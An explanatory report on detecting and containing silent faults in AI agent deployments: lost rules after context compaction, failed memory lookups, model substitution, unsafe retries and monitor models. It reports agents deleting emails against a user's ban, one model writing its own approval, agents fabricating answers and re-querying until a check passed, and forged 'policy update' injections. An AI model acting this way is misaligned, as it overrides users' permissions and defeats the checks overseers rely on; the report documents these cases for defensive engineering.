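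The number of files Claude read for every edit also fell, from 6.6 between 30 January and 12 February to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. These figures are stronger evidence of a change in behaviour because they don't depend on the estimate of hidden reasoning.

They don't establish its cause, however, because the user's work had changed too. The user ran one to three sessions at once in February and between five and more than ten in March, across more projects. A script that caught Claude stopping early or avoiding responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but this is hard to interpret because the user seems to have built the script in response to those problems.

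The table compares the main claims with Anthropic's responses.

| Claim in the audit | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Reasoning became shorter from February | Cherny acknowledged two changes that could have affected it: from 9 February the model decided how long to reason, and in early March the default effort fell |
| The decline coincided with the hiding of reasoning from users | Cherny said that hiding it changed only the display |
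| The amount of reasoning seemed to vary with demand on the servers | A spokesperson said Anthropic does not degrade its models to serve demand |
| Claude had become worse at complex engineering | Anthropic later confirmed three changes that had reduced quality, but not the audit's measurements |

InfoQ considers the reported symptoms a close match for the three causes Anthropic identified, but the dates only partly fit. The reasoning bug began on 26 March, so it could have affected only the last week of the data. The word limit began on 16 April, after the audit ended. Neither can explain a decline in February or early March. The audit detected a change in behaviour from users' own logs, but it did not isolate the bug that Anthropic later fixed.

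The missing reasoning text also limits what other users can check. McCanna complains that the local files don't let users reconstruct the reasoning behind an agent's actions, and that the feature for displaying it returns only a summary. The audit includes a request for Anthropic to report the number of reasoning tokens in each response. These counts would reveal a drop in new reasoning, but not whether the harness had sent the old reasoning back.

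### Whether a model can tell that text is missing

A deleted message leaves no gap in the request. The model may still detect the deletion from a placeholder left by the harness or a reference to something missing, such as "go ahead with the list" when there is no list. Without these clues, the remaining text can look like a complete conversation.

Zhu and colleagues' small on-device model usually asked for a missing fact, but even a model that does this may overlook a missing prohibition. It can delete newsletters, for example, without knowing that anyone has forbidden it. In Chen's experiment, models whose rule had been lost in a summary broke it about as often, on average, as models that had never had one, so if they noticed the loss, it made little difference to what they did.

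An assistant's own account of what it remembers can be wrong too, as when Mem0 declined to answer although its store held the relevant memories. The Claude Code audit may contain a related mistake. Cherny suggested that when Claude analysed transcripts in which the reasoning was hidden, it might not have realized that the reasoning had taken place. A user who asks an assistant to diagnose its own faults from incomplete logs could similarly be told that something didn't happen when it just wasn't in the logs.

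Written reasoning doesn't reliably show which text influenced an answer, even when the model received all the text it should have. A commenter under bcherny's post quotes an Anthropic study of models that used hints to answer questions. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The study tested older models and concerned text they had received. Still, if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a rule, that is only weak evidence that the rule was missing from the request.

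A more direct test would delete a message from some conversations, leave others intact, and ask the model in each case whether anything was missing. The intact conversations are essential because a model that always reports a gap would catch every deletion without being able to tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

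## How a deployment can detect these faults

Because a model often can't detect missing text, the harness has to check for it. It can compare the request it is about to send with what the operator and user meant the model to receive.

### Checks on the assembled request

The simplest check covers the system prompt. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text almost always changes the hash. If the operator stores the hash of the approved prompt, the harness can hash the current prompt on every turn and compare the two to catch a missing or altered prompt. The hash has to exclude parts that change legitimately, such as the date, or the check would flag those changes as faults.

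For the other rules, the harness needs a list kept outside the conversation. In the email example, the list would include the user's ban on deletion. The pseudocode below combines these checks with others on length, memory and settings.

```
before each model call, after all trimming:
    if hash(system_prompt) != approved_hash:
        flag("system prompt missing or changed")
    for rule in active_rules:
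        if rule.text not in trusted_parts(request):
            flag("rule missing", rule.id)
    if tokens_after < tokens_before and no cut was logged:
        flag("unexplained cut")
    if memory_status == "lookup failed":
        flag("memory unavailable")
    if (model, effort, output_limit) != configured_values:
        flag("settings changed")
    save(hashes, token counts, memory_status, settings, flags)

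after each reply:
    if reply.model != model:
        flag("different model answered")
    if reply.input_tokens is far below tokens_after:
        flag("provider may have cut the input")
```

If the harness ran the checks before trimming the history, it would approve text that the model never received. When the provider trims the history, the evidence comes back with the reply, as the token count did in the OpenAI forum case.

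The search for each rule should cover only the system prompt, the user's own messages and any text the harness adds. Otherwise, the check would pass if an email quoted the rule, even if the rule itself were missing. An exact search also fails when a summary has reworded the rule, so summaries need a different check.

A memory search should return separate codes for "no memories" and "lookup failed". The operator could then distinguish a user with no recorded allergies from a user whose penicillin allergy note was unreachable. The codes would not help if the search ran normally but ranked the note too low.

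Checking the model's name in the reply would have exposed the Codex rerouting, but it would not expose a provider's server that runs the right model badly.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes saving a small record every time a harness moves text, for example when it reads a tool result, assembles a request, compacts the history or writes a memory. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable. The harness writes the records because a model may misreport what it read. In a test of 20,000 operations, writing a record and running the fixed checks took a median of 82 microseconds for compaction and 12 to 22 microseconds for other operations. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand would take up about half a megabyte.

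They then compared several kinds of log on 240 multi-step runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault. OpenTelemetry, the first row in the table, is a widely used standard for recording what software does.

| What the log contains | Faulty runs caught (%) | Clean runs wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry records of model and tool activity | 23.3 | 35.0 |
| Tool calls only | 16.7 | 0 |
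| Records of every transfer, with fixed checks | 91.7 | 0 |
| The full set of transfer records | 98.3 | 0 |

The fixed checks missed only some summaries that had lost a rule but kept every name and identifier the program searched for. An operator would probably get worse results, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the six kinds of fault and also designed the records to catch them.

A run can also go wrong when the request is correct. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which an agent undid a step and the harness removed the step's text from the request, but the server kept a processed version of it. The leftover data changed the model's decision in 25 of 63 cases. To catch this, the harness has to record which server session it is using, but some commercial providers don't reveal that.

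### Checking whether rules survive a summary

A summary audit starts with a list of the user's rules. After each compaction, a model checks whether the summary still contains each rule. Shah and Kathrotia recommend extracting the rules before any tool output enters the conversation, so that a malicious email can't alter the list. They also recommend saving the checking model's prompt and answer for later review.

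Salle and colleagues ran essentially this audit on real coding sessions, and their two judges gave different counts of the constraints the summaries had dropped. An operator who relies on one judge should have a person check a sample of its verdicts. The audit should also report prohibitions separately, so that a high overall retention rate doesn't hide their loss.

In the simulated inbox, such an audit, if accurate, would have flagged 75 of the 100 sessions after compaction, including 28 of the 30 in which Wang and colleagues found unauthorized deletions. The other 47 flags would also have been correct, because the rule was gone even though the agent hadn't deleted anything. In the remaining two sessions with deletions, the rule was still in the summary, so only a check on the delete command itself could have caught them.

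An operator can't audit the contents of encrypted summaries like the ones OpenAI's servers return, so an operator who uses them would have to keep the rules elsewhere in the request and check for them there.

### Checking tool results with extra queries

Dip and colleagues found silent faults in public research APIs by deliberately making three kinds of mistake in their requests.

| Mistake in the request | Silent response | APIs affected |
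|---|---|---|
| Wrong name for a filter | Ignores the filter | 10 of 15 |
| Too many records requested per page | Returns fewer records | 6 of 14 |
| Typo in a filter's value, such as a bad date | Ignores the filter | 3 of 14 |

Nothing in such a response looks wrong, so their system, SilentGuard, sends further queries and tests whether the answers are consistent. For a filtered count, it uses this identity, where *N* is the count the service returns, *F* is the other conditions and *C* is the condition under test:

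*N*(*F* and *C*) + *N*(*F* and not *C*) = *N*(*F*)

The harness can detect an ignored date filter without having the right answer in advance. Suppose a mailbox contains 300 newsletters, 120 of them more than a year old. A working mail service returns 120 for the old ones and 180 for the rest, which add up to 300. If the service ignores the date filter, it returns 300 both times, and the counts add up to 600 instead.

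This takes two extra queries for each condition. A test that needs fewer queries changes the filter's value and checks whether the count changes. It caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that the real APIs had ignored. The test that needs the fewest compares the filter's name with the provider's published list, but it misses typos in the value. On 15 queries with typos in the value, the identity or the changed-value test caught every typo, and neither flagged the correctly spelled versions.

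The identity's main weakness is that it misses errors a service makes consistently. If a search for "news" also returns every result for "newspaper", the counts still add up. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 wrong answers that had passed their other checks on real APIs, and the identity would have caught only eight. In 38 cases the agent had sent a query that was consistent but didn't match the question, and in the other 14 it had used only one condition.

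They also wrote six new kinds of fault after finishing the system. Across 216 tasks, the check raised 122 alarms. Of these, 79 were for wrong counts and 43 were for counts that happened to be right even though the service was faulty. The check missed 53 wrong counts.

A model can act as the detector instead. When a judge model received the results of the extra queries, it flagged 82.4% of faulted runs and 13.9% of clean ones. A different method, which learns what normal responses look like, was useless for these faults because it raised an alarm in 3.5% of faulted runs and 6.2% of clean ones.

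### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that catches 82.4% of faults can still produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 runs have a fault:

faulted runs flagged: 200 × 0.824 ≈ 165

clean runs flagged: 9,800 × 0.139 ≈ 1,362

share of flags that are right: 165 ÷ (165 + 1,362) ≈ 11%

An engineer would investigate about nine flags for each real fault found, and 35 faulted runs would go unflagged. The 2% fault rate is only an illustration. If a quarter of runs were faulty, about two thirds of the flags would be correct.

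Relying on agents to report problems would be worse. Kraishan found that agents reported problems in 58.8% of runs with quiet faults and 26.8% of clean runs. At those rates, if 2% of runs were faulty, only about 4% of the reports would be right.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few faults. For half of the judge's flags to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 13.9% to about 1.7%. If the deployment added an independent check with the same error rates and acted only when both raised a flag, about 42% of those flags would be right. But two models reading the same data are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

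A fixed comparison, such as a hash or the count identity, is a better first alarm because it should almost never fail when the system is working correctly. Dip and colleagues applied the identity to 49 correct answers and found no false alarms, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The identity can also fail on a healthy service if totals change between queries or some records have missing values.

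### Why average scores are weak alarms

Many operators track an average, such as the share of test tasks that the assistant completes. Small changes in an average are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose an operator compares success before and after a change, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of trials needed in each group is approximately

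*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. For a fall from 80% to 77%, this gives

7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900

Now suppose a fault cuts success from 80% to 40%, but only on 1% of traffic. The overall average falls by 0.4 percentage points, to 79.6%:

7.85 × (0.160 + 0.162) ÷ 0.004² ≈ 158,000

If the operator could compare the affected 1% with everyone else, a little over 20 trials in each group would be enough. It therefore helps to record the server, software version, model and session length with each result, and to compare results across these groups. But comparing many groups brings back false alarms. With 200 groups and a 5% threshold, about ten would look worse by chance.

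This helps explain why the Claude Code problems, which affected different users at different times, were hard to find. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce them at first. The company had similar difficulty with the 2025 server faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, it admitted that it had failed to notice them for too long.

After the 2026 faults, Anthropic announced that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed the system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce quality, with time for observation. A gradual release also creates a comparison group, because some users still have the old version.

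Task scores can hold steady even when summaries omit rules, so an operator who wants to detect the omission has to measure rule-breaking directly. Running more trials won't help if the operator measures only task scores.

### Testing before release

Operators can cause faults deliberately before users encounter them. AgentCheck, an open-source tool by Mazumder and Lia, runs an agent normally and saves every tool response, then repeats the task with one response altered and the others replayed. Any call that the agent didn't make the first time goes to the real tool, so the test needs tools that can't do any damage.

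The tool comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of fault. The table shows how many each agent passed, out of 40 in each category. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran under two harnesses and got the same totals with both.

| Category and faults | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool execution: timeout, server error, denied permission, renamed field | 39 | 40 | 39 | 26 |
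| Data quality: outdated value, contradiction, answer to a different question, unexpected empty result | 29 | 19 | 15 | 13 |
| Security: hidden instruction in a result, hidden instruction in a tool's description, false claim, instruction to send data elsewhere | 37 | 37 | 35 | 38 |
| Total out of 120 | 105 | 96 | 89 | 77 |

Across all five setups, agents passed 92% of the tests on tool execution and on security but only 48% of those on data quality. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current, although the tool's response included the year.

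An operator can apply a fix and replay the same fault to see whether the agent now passes. A pass applies only to that fault in that scenario. AgentCheck also injects one fault at a time, so it doesn't test what happens when, for example, a memory lookup fails just after a compaction.

Random variation between runs complicates these comparisons. Mazumder and Lia set the models to choose the most probable output each time, and 36 scenarios gave identical results when repeated. Kraishan used ordinary random sampling, and two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. If an assistant samples its replies randomly, testers need to run each scenario several times, both with and without the fault.

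The test software should also confirm that the fault occurred. In Kraishan's tests, timeouts took effect in 99% of the planned trials, but the missing-tool fault took effect in only 71%, because the agent never called the tool in the rest. Without this check, the software would count those remaining trials as successful recoveries.

AgentCheck alters what tools return and leaves the rest of the request unchanged. The same approach would work for faults in the harness. An operator could replay a recorded session without its system prompt, delete a rule from a summary, or make the memory search time out, and then see whether the checks detect the fault.

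### Testing from outside whether the model has changed

An operator who uses another company's model can't inspect its servers, but can send the same test requests regularly and compare the replies. Researchers have developed several cheap ways to do this.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour and asked for one token back, along with the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares their averages over time. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year. Over more than four months, the team monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

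The team had no independent record of what had changed. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they couldn't share details. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs.

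A later method needs only the text of the reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for short prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two next tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can then make one more likely than the other. The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. One of these was confirmed in the public log of the provider Together AI, which had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Checking one endpoint every hour would cost about $0.52 a year at the average price of those monitored.

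These methods detect that something has changed since the first test. Other audits test whether a provider is serving the model it advertises, including when it substitutes another model for only some requests. Substitution is difficult to detect because honest providers use different settings and add their own system prompts, which also change the replies.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for a substitute model by running its own copy of the advertised model and measuring how improbable each reply is under that copy. Different settings tend to shift this measure for all replies together, so the audit corrects for the shift. It then counts the individual replies that are still improbable, which a substitute model produces.

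When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier Qwen model served from its developer's own platform. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. At 6.9%, an operator who ran the audit daily would get about two false alarms a month. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in provider charges. The audit requires a copy of the advertised model, so an outside auditor can't use it on Claude or GPT.

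*KBF* (2026) avoids that requirement by comparing a reseller with the model's official API, using questions near the limit of the model's knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller a meaningful amount of money. It wrongly rejected none of the 16 genuine endpoints, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates what share of requests a gateway sends to another model, after a small pilot to determine how many test requests are needed.

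Such audits can expose large substitutions. *Real Money, Fake Models* describes a reseller that charged the official GPT-5 price for replies that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025). Test requests that resemble ordinary traffic are harder to recognise.

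An audit can also miss accidental misrouting. If 1% of requests go to the wrong servers, 200 test requests would produce only about two bad replies. If the routing is sticky, as it was during the 2025 Claude faults, the auditor's session might never reach those servers.

### The privacy cost of keeping full requests

Full requests are the best evidence of what went wrong, but they contain everything the assistant read. For an email assistant, that includes messages from people who never agreed to use it. Logging full requests would also store early messages again on every turn.

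Many checks don't need the text. A hash can confirm that the system prompt is unchanged, and token counts can reveal that text was cut. Ordinary hashes can expose short personal facts, though, because someone could hash a list of common allergies and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and a separate encrypted or access-controlled store for text that a reviewer may need. Screenshots are harder to protect because an auditor needs the original image, and a thousand of them can take up gigabytes.

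A hash can't show whether a reworded rule still means the same thing, so summary audits need readable text. If the judge model belongs to another company, the audit sends that text outside the operator's systems. Mazumder and Lia warn that anyone who uses AgentCheck on real user data is responsible for having a lawful basis for that transfer.

Keeping full text for only a sample of conversations reduces exposure, but it also reduces the chance of having the evidence. If a fault affects ten conversations and the operator keeps a random 1% of all conversations, there is about a 10% chance that the log contains any of the affected ones. Keeping the full text whenever a lightweight check flags a conversation would use storage better, but it would not keep conversations whose faults the checks miss.

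## Keeping rules in force when context or tools fail

When a check finds that compaction has removed a rule, the harness can restore the rule before sending the request. It can also reinsert the rules after every compaction without waiting for a check, which Chen calls pinning. The harness stores the standing instructions outside the history it summarizes and adds them back word for word.

### What pinning can and cannot do

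Pinning ended the violations in Chen's main experiment and added only about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Chen also tested whether pinned rules made agents refuse permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. Agents completed 99% of these tasks with a pinned rule and 90% with the rule in an uncut history.

Chen then tried to break pinning, with 60 runs for each test. There were no violations when the harness pinned the relevant rule among 15 others. When a tool result contained a false notice that the rule no longer applied, and the harness then summarized that result, the violation rate was 2%. A forged "operator policy update" in the recent, unsummarized messages raised the rate to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as one that no message could override reduced this to 10%, a difference of only four runs.

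The forgery works because real and fake updates both reach the model as text. Chen concludes that real changes need a trusted channel outside the conversation. For example, the operator could change a rule on a settings page, and the harness would ignore any email that claimed to change it.

Pinning ensures that the model receives a rule, but the model can still break it, as the agent in the simulated inbox sometimes did after the user restated the rule. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models in conversations of up to 12 turns and found that in 88.6% of failures, the model could still state the rule when asked.

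Zhu and Yuan also tried repeating the rule on every turn, checking each answer and allowing up to two retries. The share of answers that completed the task and followed the rule rose from 54% to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 88% to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Repeating the rule added about 13% to the token count. With the checks and retries, Gemini's replies took about twice as long.

### Extracting the rules automatically

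Chen's method needs a rule that the harness can quote, so something has to select which rules to pin. Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which reads each user message as it arrives. It also receives the previous reply, so that it can interpret phrases like "do that going forward", and the list of instructions already recorded, so that it doesn't add duplicates. It records only instructions that would clearly still apply several turns later. After each compaction, the harness adds the list to the summary.

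The table gives averages across the compaction methods, as percentages.

| Scenario | Rules kept in the summary | Rules kept in the list | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| Research | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 |
| Chat | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 |

The extra processing took 0.03 seconds for a research history with one user message and up to 12.93 seconds for a chat history with about 257. The extractor was weakest on rules about actions, the type that includes the ban on deletion, and caught 88.2% of them. If the misses were independent, a user with five such rules would have a 47% chance of losing at least one from the list:

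1 − 0.882⁵ ≈ 0.47

The extractor reads only the user's messages, so it would also miss a rule the assistant found in a policy file. The retention figures count missed rules but not invented ones, such as a one-off request that the extractor records as permanent.

### Keeping the full history on disk

A harness can also save the whole history to a file before each compaction and give the file's location in the summary. When Salle and colleagues tested this on reproducing papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same as with ordinary summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, although the sample was small.

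These scores don't show whether the agents recovered lost rules. A saved copy alone probably helps little with that, because an agent that has lost a rule has no reason to search for it. The copy is more useful to the harness, which can search it to rebuild an incomplete list.

### Rules that change, conflict or expire

Reinserting an outdated list of rules can be worse than reinserting none. Zhu and Yuan tested 35 conversations in which the user had revoked or changed a rule. Models followed the old rule once when they had only the conversation, 26 times when the harness reinserted the old list, and never when it reinserted an updated one. Wang and colleagues' procedure adds rules but has no step for removing them, so it could cause this error. Shah and Kathrotia cite a similar result for long-term memory. When facts changed, stores that only added entries did worse than no memory.

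Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, proposes recording a state for every instruction. The table applies Yang's six states to the email assistant.

| State | Example | What applies now |
|---|---|---|
| Active | "Don't delete anything without approval" | The rule |
| Superseded | The user asked for a daily summary, then for a weekly one | The weekly summary |
| Revoked | The user says to stop copying them on replies | No copies |
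| Expired | "Leave the newsletters alone today", said yesterday | No restriction on newsletters |
| Dormant | "If the accountant writes, flag it", and the accountant hasn't written | Nothing yet, but the harness keeps the rule |
| Conflict | The user wants to skip a confirmation that the operator requires | The operator's rule |

Temporary exceptions are easy to record wrongly. If a user says "Just this once, delete them without asking," the ban on deleting without asking should return after that task. If the harness records the exception as a revocation, it removes the ban permanently.

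Even a correct list may not cancel an old instruction that is still in the conversation. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) gave models several coding requirements and then withdrew one. Qwen3-8B still followed the withdrawn requirement in about 1% of cases when there had been two requirements and 40% when there had been eight. Stronger models almost never did. Replacing the conversation with a single up-to-date specification greatly reduced the problem, and a one-sentence note about the withdrawal achieved about a third of that improvement. The harness should therefore record that a rule has ended instead of just erasing it.

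The position of a correction can also matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that was instructed to read a file even when it had no file tools, which made four test cases time out. Placing a correction below the original instruction fixed two of them. Moving it above the instruction and stating that it took priority fixed all four. This test was very small. A harness that rewrites its list avoids the problem because it never sends both the original instruction and the correction.

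### Permissions enforced in code

A reminder still leaves the decision to the model. For some actions, the harness can make the decision itself by refusing to run the tool:

```
before running delete_email(ids):
    approval = find_user_approval("delete", ids)
    if approval is missing, used or expired:
        block("deletion needs the user's approval")
    else:
        mark approval as used
        run delete_email(ids)
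```

A check like this would have stopped every unauthorized deletion in the simulated inbox, whether or not the summary included the rule. The approval has to come from a button or another input that the model can't produce, because in one session the model wrote its own approval. It should also list the exact messages, so that approval to delete 12 newsletters doesn't cover a thirteenth.

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that converts written policies into checks of this kind. It never accepts the agent's own claim that a user has agreed, and each confirmation covers only one attempt. When it blocks a call, the error message names the rule, so an agent whose context summary had left out the rule would see it again.

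An agent may be able to get around a check, for example by running a script that deletes files directly. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore enforces rules in the operating system, where they also apply to programs the agent starts. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. An agent wrote the rules for that test, and translating a broadly worded policy into specific system actions is difficult.

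Code also can't enforce a condition that nobody wrote down, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. A check on the delete tool would not stop an assistant from marking every newsletter as spam, and some mail services automatically delete spam later. Read-only access would prevent both deleting messages and marking them as spam, but then the assistant couldn't tidy the inbox even with approval.

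### Rules that code cannot check

A program can enforce "do not delete" because the tool call specifies the action and the messages. It can't do the same for "write gently to this customer" because a call to send an email doesn't show whether the text is gentle, which depends on the customer and on what has happened before. A list of forbidden words would let some cold messages through and block some kind ones.

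*TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections of a coding agent into rules for later tasks. It writes programs to check simple rules and uses a model for rules that need interpretation. If no check proves reliable for a clear rule, the system still gives the agent that rule as guidance, but it leaves ambiguous rules inactive.

The request to write gently can be enforced only if a model judges the messages; otherwise it remains guidance. Pinning therefore matters more for this request than for the ban on deletion. Code can still require a related safeguard, such as holding every message to that customer as a draft until the user has read it.

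### Making retries safe

Permission to send one email shouldn't result in two. An idempotency key prevents this when the service supports it. Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the action:

key = hash(agent, type of action, content, time period)

The harness should save the key and the original call and resend both unchanged. If the model rewords the email before retrying, a newly calculated key will be different and the service will treat the email as new. The same can happen if the retry falls in the next time period.

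*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes requiring keys for every tool that changes something. If the same key arrives again within 24 hours, the tool returns the first result without repeating the action. But if the key depends only on the content, this could block a reminder the user meant to send twice in one day.

The harness should attach the key rather than leave the choice to the model. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and a second, unnecessary one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the other was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

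Many services don't accept keys. In the test tools used for *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), only two of the 11 actions that were unsafe to repeat accepted them. Without a key, the harness has to check whether the action happened. If that can't be determined, the assistant should report that the outcome is uncertain and not try again. Automatic retries in the harness need the same restriction because they are never reported to the model.

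Repeating a search can help when the fault is brief. On tasks with a one-time quiet fault, Dip and colleagues found that sending every call twice succeeded in 60.4% of runs, compared with 47.6% for their SilentGuard system.

### Checking the answer with a Monitor

To handle tool failures, Kaynar and colleagues added a Monitor, a second model that supervises the agent, and a program that checks the agent's answer to the user. The Monitor starts after the first visible error. After each later step, it looks for patterns such as repeated identical calls, and it can add an instruction to the agent's next turn up to five times per run. Its guidance is to retry a timeout once or twice, not to retry a denied permission, and to treat partial data as unavailable if one retry doesn't fix it.

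When the agent submits its answer, these checks follow:

1. If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to restate its result.
2. If the answer is a total, count or average, the program recalculates it from the rows the tools returned and rejects a mismatch.
3. For other answers, the program rejects the result if none of its main values appears in any tool output.
4. The Monitor checks whether a remaining answer addresses the question the user asked.

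After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer and resubmit it once. An earlier version of the check only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so the researchers moved most of the checking into code.

The full system raised the share of faulted runs with correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without step 4, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. The two Llama models improved the most, each gaining about 20 percentage points in correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

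The Monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, so an operator whose agent is already a leading model might gain less. Supervision also added an average of 6.4 model calls per run. For partial results, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs the Monitor never acted, because it acts only after an error and a shortened table doesn't produce one.

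### Permission to answer "cannot be determined"

SilentGuard's count comparison catches some faults that produce no error, and Dip and colleagues tested what to do after it catches one. The table gives the percentage of faulted runs in which the model reported a wrong count.

| Response to a failed check | Seven open-weight models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
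| No check | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warning | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warning, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| Harness withholds the count | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

With only a warning, the open-weight models often reported the bad count anyway, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. Also permitting them to give no number reduced this for most of them, but the rate still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. The same permission without a warning had almost no effect, leaving 73.3% of answers wrong. A model needs both evidence that a result is bad and an acceptable alternative to reporting it.

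Permission mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer. With the warning and permission, the open-weight models gave the correct count in only 5% of faulted runs.

Withholding a failed count works better when the harness removes it from the model's input. When the count stayed visible but the harness accepted only checked counts, one model still gave wrong answers in 24.8% of runs. Agents sometimes kept sending new queries until one passed the check.

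The researchers also tried automatic repair, in which the harness recounts by another method. On the 216 tasks with new kinds of fault, repair produced 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, compared with 41 correct and 53 wrong when the harness withheld failed counts. The harness had marked 49 of the 102 wrong counts as verified.

### When to stop and when to continue

Withholding a result is a limited way of stopping. If a quarter of the catalogue requests were faulty, SilentGuard would answer 67% of them and 3.3% of its answers would be wrong. An agent with no check would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

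Let *p* be the chance that a failed check reflects a real fault, *H* the harm from continuing if it does, and *D* the cost of stopping. Stopping is better on average when

*p* × *H* > *D*

Suppose 11% of alarms are real, as in the earlier example of a judge model used to detect rare faults, and a wrong deletion takes an hour to repair. Stopping is worthwhile if it delays the user by less than about seven minutes. If the email can't be recovered, *H* is much larger, and even a weak alarm justifies a pause.

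SilentGuard similarly withholds a result that fails an exact test, such as the count comparison, but only adds a warning when the result fails a pattern learned from earlier responses, because that failure may be a false alarm. On 80 tasks where only learned patterns were available, 32.1% of runs succeeded with withholding and 33.5% with warnings, so withholding brought no visible benefit there.

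*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant that keeps running when its harness can't validate the action a rule requires, but the rule becomes only advice to the model. This prevents the harness from forcing an invalid command, such as one with the wrong window setting. The same fallback would be unsafe for a ban on deletion, because a failed check would remove the block.

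A harness can also stop only the risky part of a task, as in these examples.

| What failed | Safer response |
|---|---|
| The system prompt is missing | Stop and reload it before any reply |
| The rule against deletion is missing | Block deletions and restore the rule; searching and reading can continue |
| Memory is unavailable and the user asks about a medicine | Ask about allergies before giving a dose |
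| Memory is unavailable and the user wants a sentence corrected | Continue |
| A payment timed out and nothing shows whether it went through | Don't retry; report that the outcome is uncertain |

Stopping in the middle of an action can cause damage too. If the assistant is moving messages by copying each one and then deleting the original, the harness should finish or undo the current move before stopping, and save a list of the messages already moved.

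## Telling users, developers and regulators

After a harness detects a fault and limits the harm, users, developers and regulators may still need to know about it. Users have to decide whether to rely on an answer, and developers need enough detail to find the cause. The law requires companies to report some AI failures to regulators, but most silent faults cause far too little harm to meet the reporting thresholds.

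### What a notice should say

A useful notice includes what the assistant is missing, what that could affect and what the user should do next. "Conversation compacted" includes none of this. The table has draft notices for three faults.

| Fault | Draft notice |
|---|---|
| Compaction | "To make room, the app replaced the first two hours of this conversation with a summary. The assistant still has these rules from you: ask before deleting anything; keep the gardening newsletter. If one is missing, add it here." |
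| Failed memory lookup | "The assistant can't reach your saved notes, so this answer ignores anything you told it in earlier chats. If you have allergies or take other medicines, mention them now, or check with a pharmacist before you take a dose." |
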